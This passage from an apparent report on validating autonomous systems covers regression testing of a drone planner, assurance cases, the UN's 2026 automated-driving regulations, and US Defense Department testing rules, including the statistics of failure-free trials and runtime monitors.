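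This saves much less work after retraining, because a retrained planner's outputs will probably differ slightly in nearly every mission. The team would then have to rerun the whole batch. That batch should include easy missions as well as hard ones, since most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not reliably pass easier tests after passing harder ones.

The team should also compare the versions mission by mission. Suppose the old planner fails in 40 of the 20,000 missions. The new planner completes 30 of those 40 but fails in 25 missions that the old one completed. If the team compared only the failure rates, it would see a small improvement, from 0.2% to 0.175%, and miss the 25 new failures.

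Regression tests become less informative with repeated use, because developers adjust the system until it passes them. The Department of Defense therefore requires an independent test set that developers never see. This set shares no examples with the data used for training and earlier testing, and it includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The department also expects it to grow over time. For the drone, a separate group of testers could keep several hundred missions secret and report only how many the drone failed. They would still have to replace the missions occasionally, because developers can get some guidance even from a failure count if they receive it often enough.

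### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

The team now has flights, simulations and component tests, which it can't simply add together. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a main claim, such as "the drone is safe enough to fly at the empty industrial site", to the evidence for it. When the main claim is about safety, engineers also call it a safety case. The author divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together are enough. Part of the drone's case might look like this:

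| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The drone needs help or hits something in fewer than 5% of missions | 59 successful flights among foam obstacles, each on a different day | Foam reflects the laser as real pipes do |
| Rare combinations of conditions are not much more dangerous | 20,000 simulated missions, checked against the 59 flights | The simulator includes the site's important features |
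| The drone stays inside the boundary even if the planner fails | 299 scripted attempts to cross the geofence | The separate satellite receiver works near steel |
| A falling drone can't hit anyone | The altitude limit and a closed site | Someone has checked that the site is empty |

Setting the argument out this way shows that the 20,000 simulated missions and the 59 flights test different claims, so they cannot be counted together as evidence for one claim. It also shows which claims a change to the system would weaken. For example, a new laser would weaken the first two claims but leave the last two largely intact.

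Uncertainty accumulates across the case. If three of the claims each depend on a statistical test with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one test gives a misleadingly good result could be as high as 15%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the team would need about 98.3% confidence in each test, which raises the number of failure-free flights needed for the first claim from 59 to 80. The assumptions in the last column add doubt that the team can't calculate, so it should look for evidence against them, for instance by pointing the laser at a real pipe and a foam one on the ground.

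The people who write an assurance case usually want approval and may overlook evidence against it, so an independent reviewer can help. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts this but argues that the reviewer could work in a separate part of the same company, because an outsider would need access to the company's secrets. An internal reviewer may know the system better, but she still depends on the company for her job.

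### UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which belong to separate international agreements. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

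The manufacturer has to supply several kinds of evidence:

- An audited safety management system, which covers how the company handles risk from design to retirement.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- A safety case that connects the tests to the claim of no unreasonable risk.
- Monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into service.

Regulators would also judge whether the simulations and other test environments are suitable, and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft.

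Adoption does not by itself make No. 26 national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country in the agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

A report of the forum's March 2026 session, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption, but its main criticism was of this approach. It objected that the draft gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could never be sure it had tested enough. It also argued that nobody can yet measure the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", and that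 no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft required.

The Alliance also objected to some of the detailed rules. Under the draft, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considered this impossible to guarantee because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and physics limits braking. It preferred a standard based on unreasonable risk. It also thought the reporting rules would cover trivial incidents, such as one that leads someone to buy a bandage at a pharmacy.

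Regulators have good reason to prefer a safety case to a fixed benchmark. If a regulation set a maximum death rate and required a manufacturer to prove by driving that it had met it, the manufacturer would need to drive something like the 11 billion miles. A fixed list of track tests would be quick to pass, but developers could tune their vehicles to it. A safety case lets a regulator consider different kinds of evidence together, and monitoring continues to test its claims once the vehicles are on the road. However, two regulators could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

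Draft guidance from May 2026 may narrow that gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the draft, which gives explanations and examples on the credibility of simulations, safety cases and other requirements. But the guidance creates no new obligations, so it can't set a binding threshold. The shortage of expert assessors is harder to fix, because a regulation that relies on judgement needs more of them than one that relies on fixed tests.

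Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight* reports that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, responded to the draft by urging regulators to adopt clear, enforceable standards and to evaluate these systems as drivers rather than as vehicle features. The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the final rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. The working group is due to meet again in December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, monitoring and the assessment of a competent and careful driver on its agenda, along with end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model may handle most of the steps from sensing to steering. Testers have few separate components to examine in such a model.

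### The Defense Department's evidence rules

The Department of Defense's manual requires evidence throughout a system's life. Programmes have to decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests, and monitor the system during use for changes in its design or surroundings. Testers also have to help detect data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from those the model was trained and tested on. If performance drops, the system should be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

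The manual also suggests using more than the number of runs to judge whether there has been enough testing. One measure is how much the test data differ from the training data. Another is whether the test data contain the same interactions between conditions as the real environment. A test set with many examples of low sun and many of poor satellite reception, but none of both together, would do badly on the second measure.

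The manual's largest gap is that it concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models. It therefore doesn't cover a planner that learned its route choices by reinforcement learning, or an agent built on a language model. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for these systems mature. That is more honest than applying unsuitable rules, but it leaves testers without detailed requirements for some of the systems that most need them.

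*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, recommended that the department provide shared, validated simulation tools for testing so that programmes would stop building their own from scratch. It also called for measurable versions of principles such as "equitability", and for test safety policies that recognise the lower risk to human life when nobody is on board. The department's later guidebook on autonomous systems addresses some of these concerns with advice on simulation and runtime assurance, but it doesn't provide every programme with a validated simulator.

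CNAS also recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising their performance measures. A team can do this and still set its criterion in advance, as long as it changes the measure between sets of runs and doesn't use the new measure to reclassify an old failure as a pass.

The department also holds that a validated runtime monitor lowers the amount of evidence required about the software it limits. This can greatly reduce testing. Suppose the drone's team wants to show with 95% confidence that collisions occur in fewer than one mission in 10,000. Testing the complete drone would take 29,956 missions without a collision. The team could instead show that the planner gives a dangerous command in fewer than 1% of missions, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of those commands. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000. For 95% confidence in both results together, 368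 failure-free tests of each component are enough, or 736 in all.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor works as well on the planner's real mistakes as it did in its own tests. As with the geofence, an error in a shared position estimate could make both fail at once. If the monitor then missed half of the planner's dangerous commands, the collision rate could be as high as 0.5%, 50 times the calculated limit.

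A defender of the department's position could reply that a monitor is usually much simpler than the software it limits. Engineers can often read its rules and prove some of its properties, and a scripted controller can send it hundreds of dangerous commands in a day. The team can also give the monitor its own sensors and test it on mistakes the real planner made in simulation. These precautions justify accepting less evidence for the hazards the monitor covers, but not for the rest of the mission, such as whether the drone photographs the right equipment.
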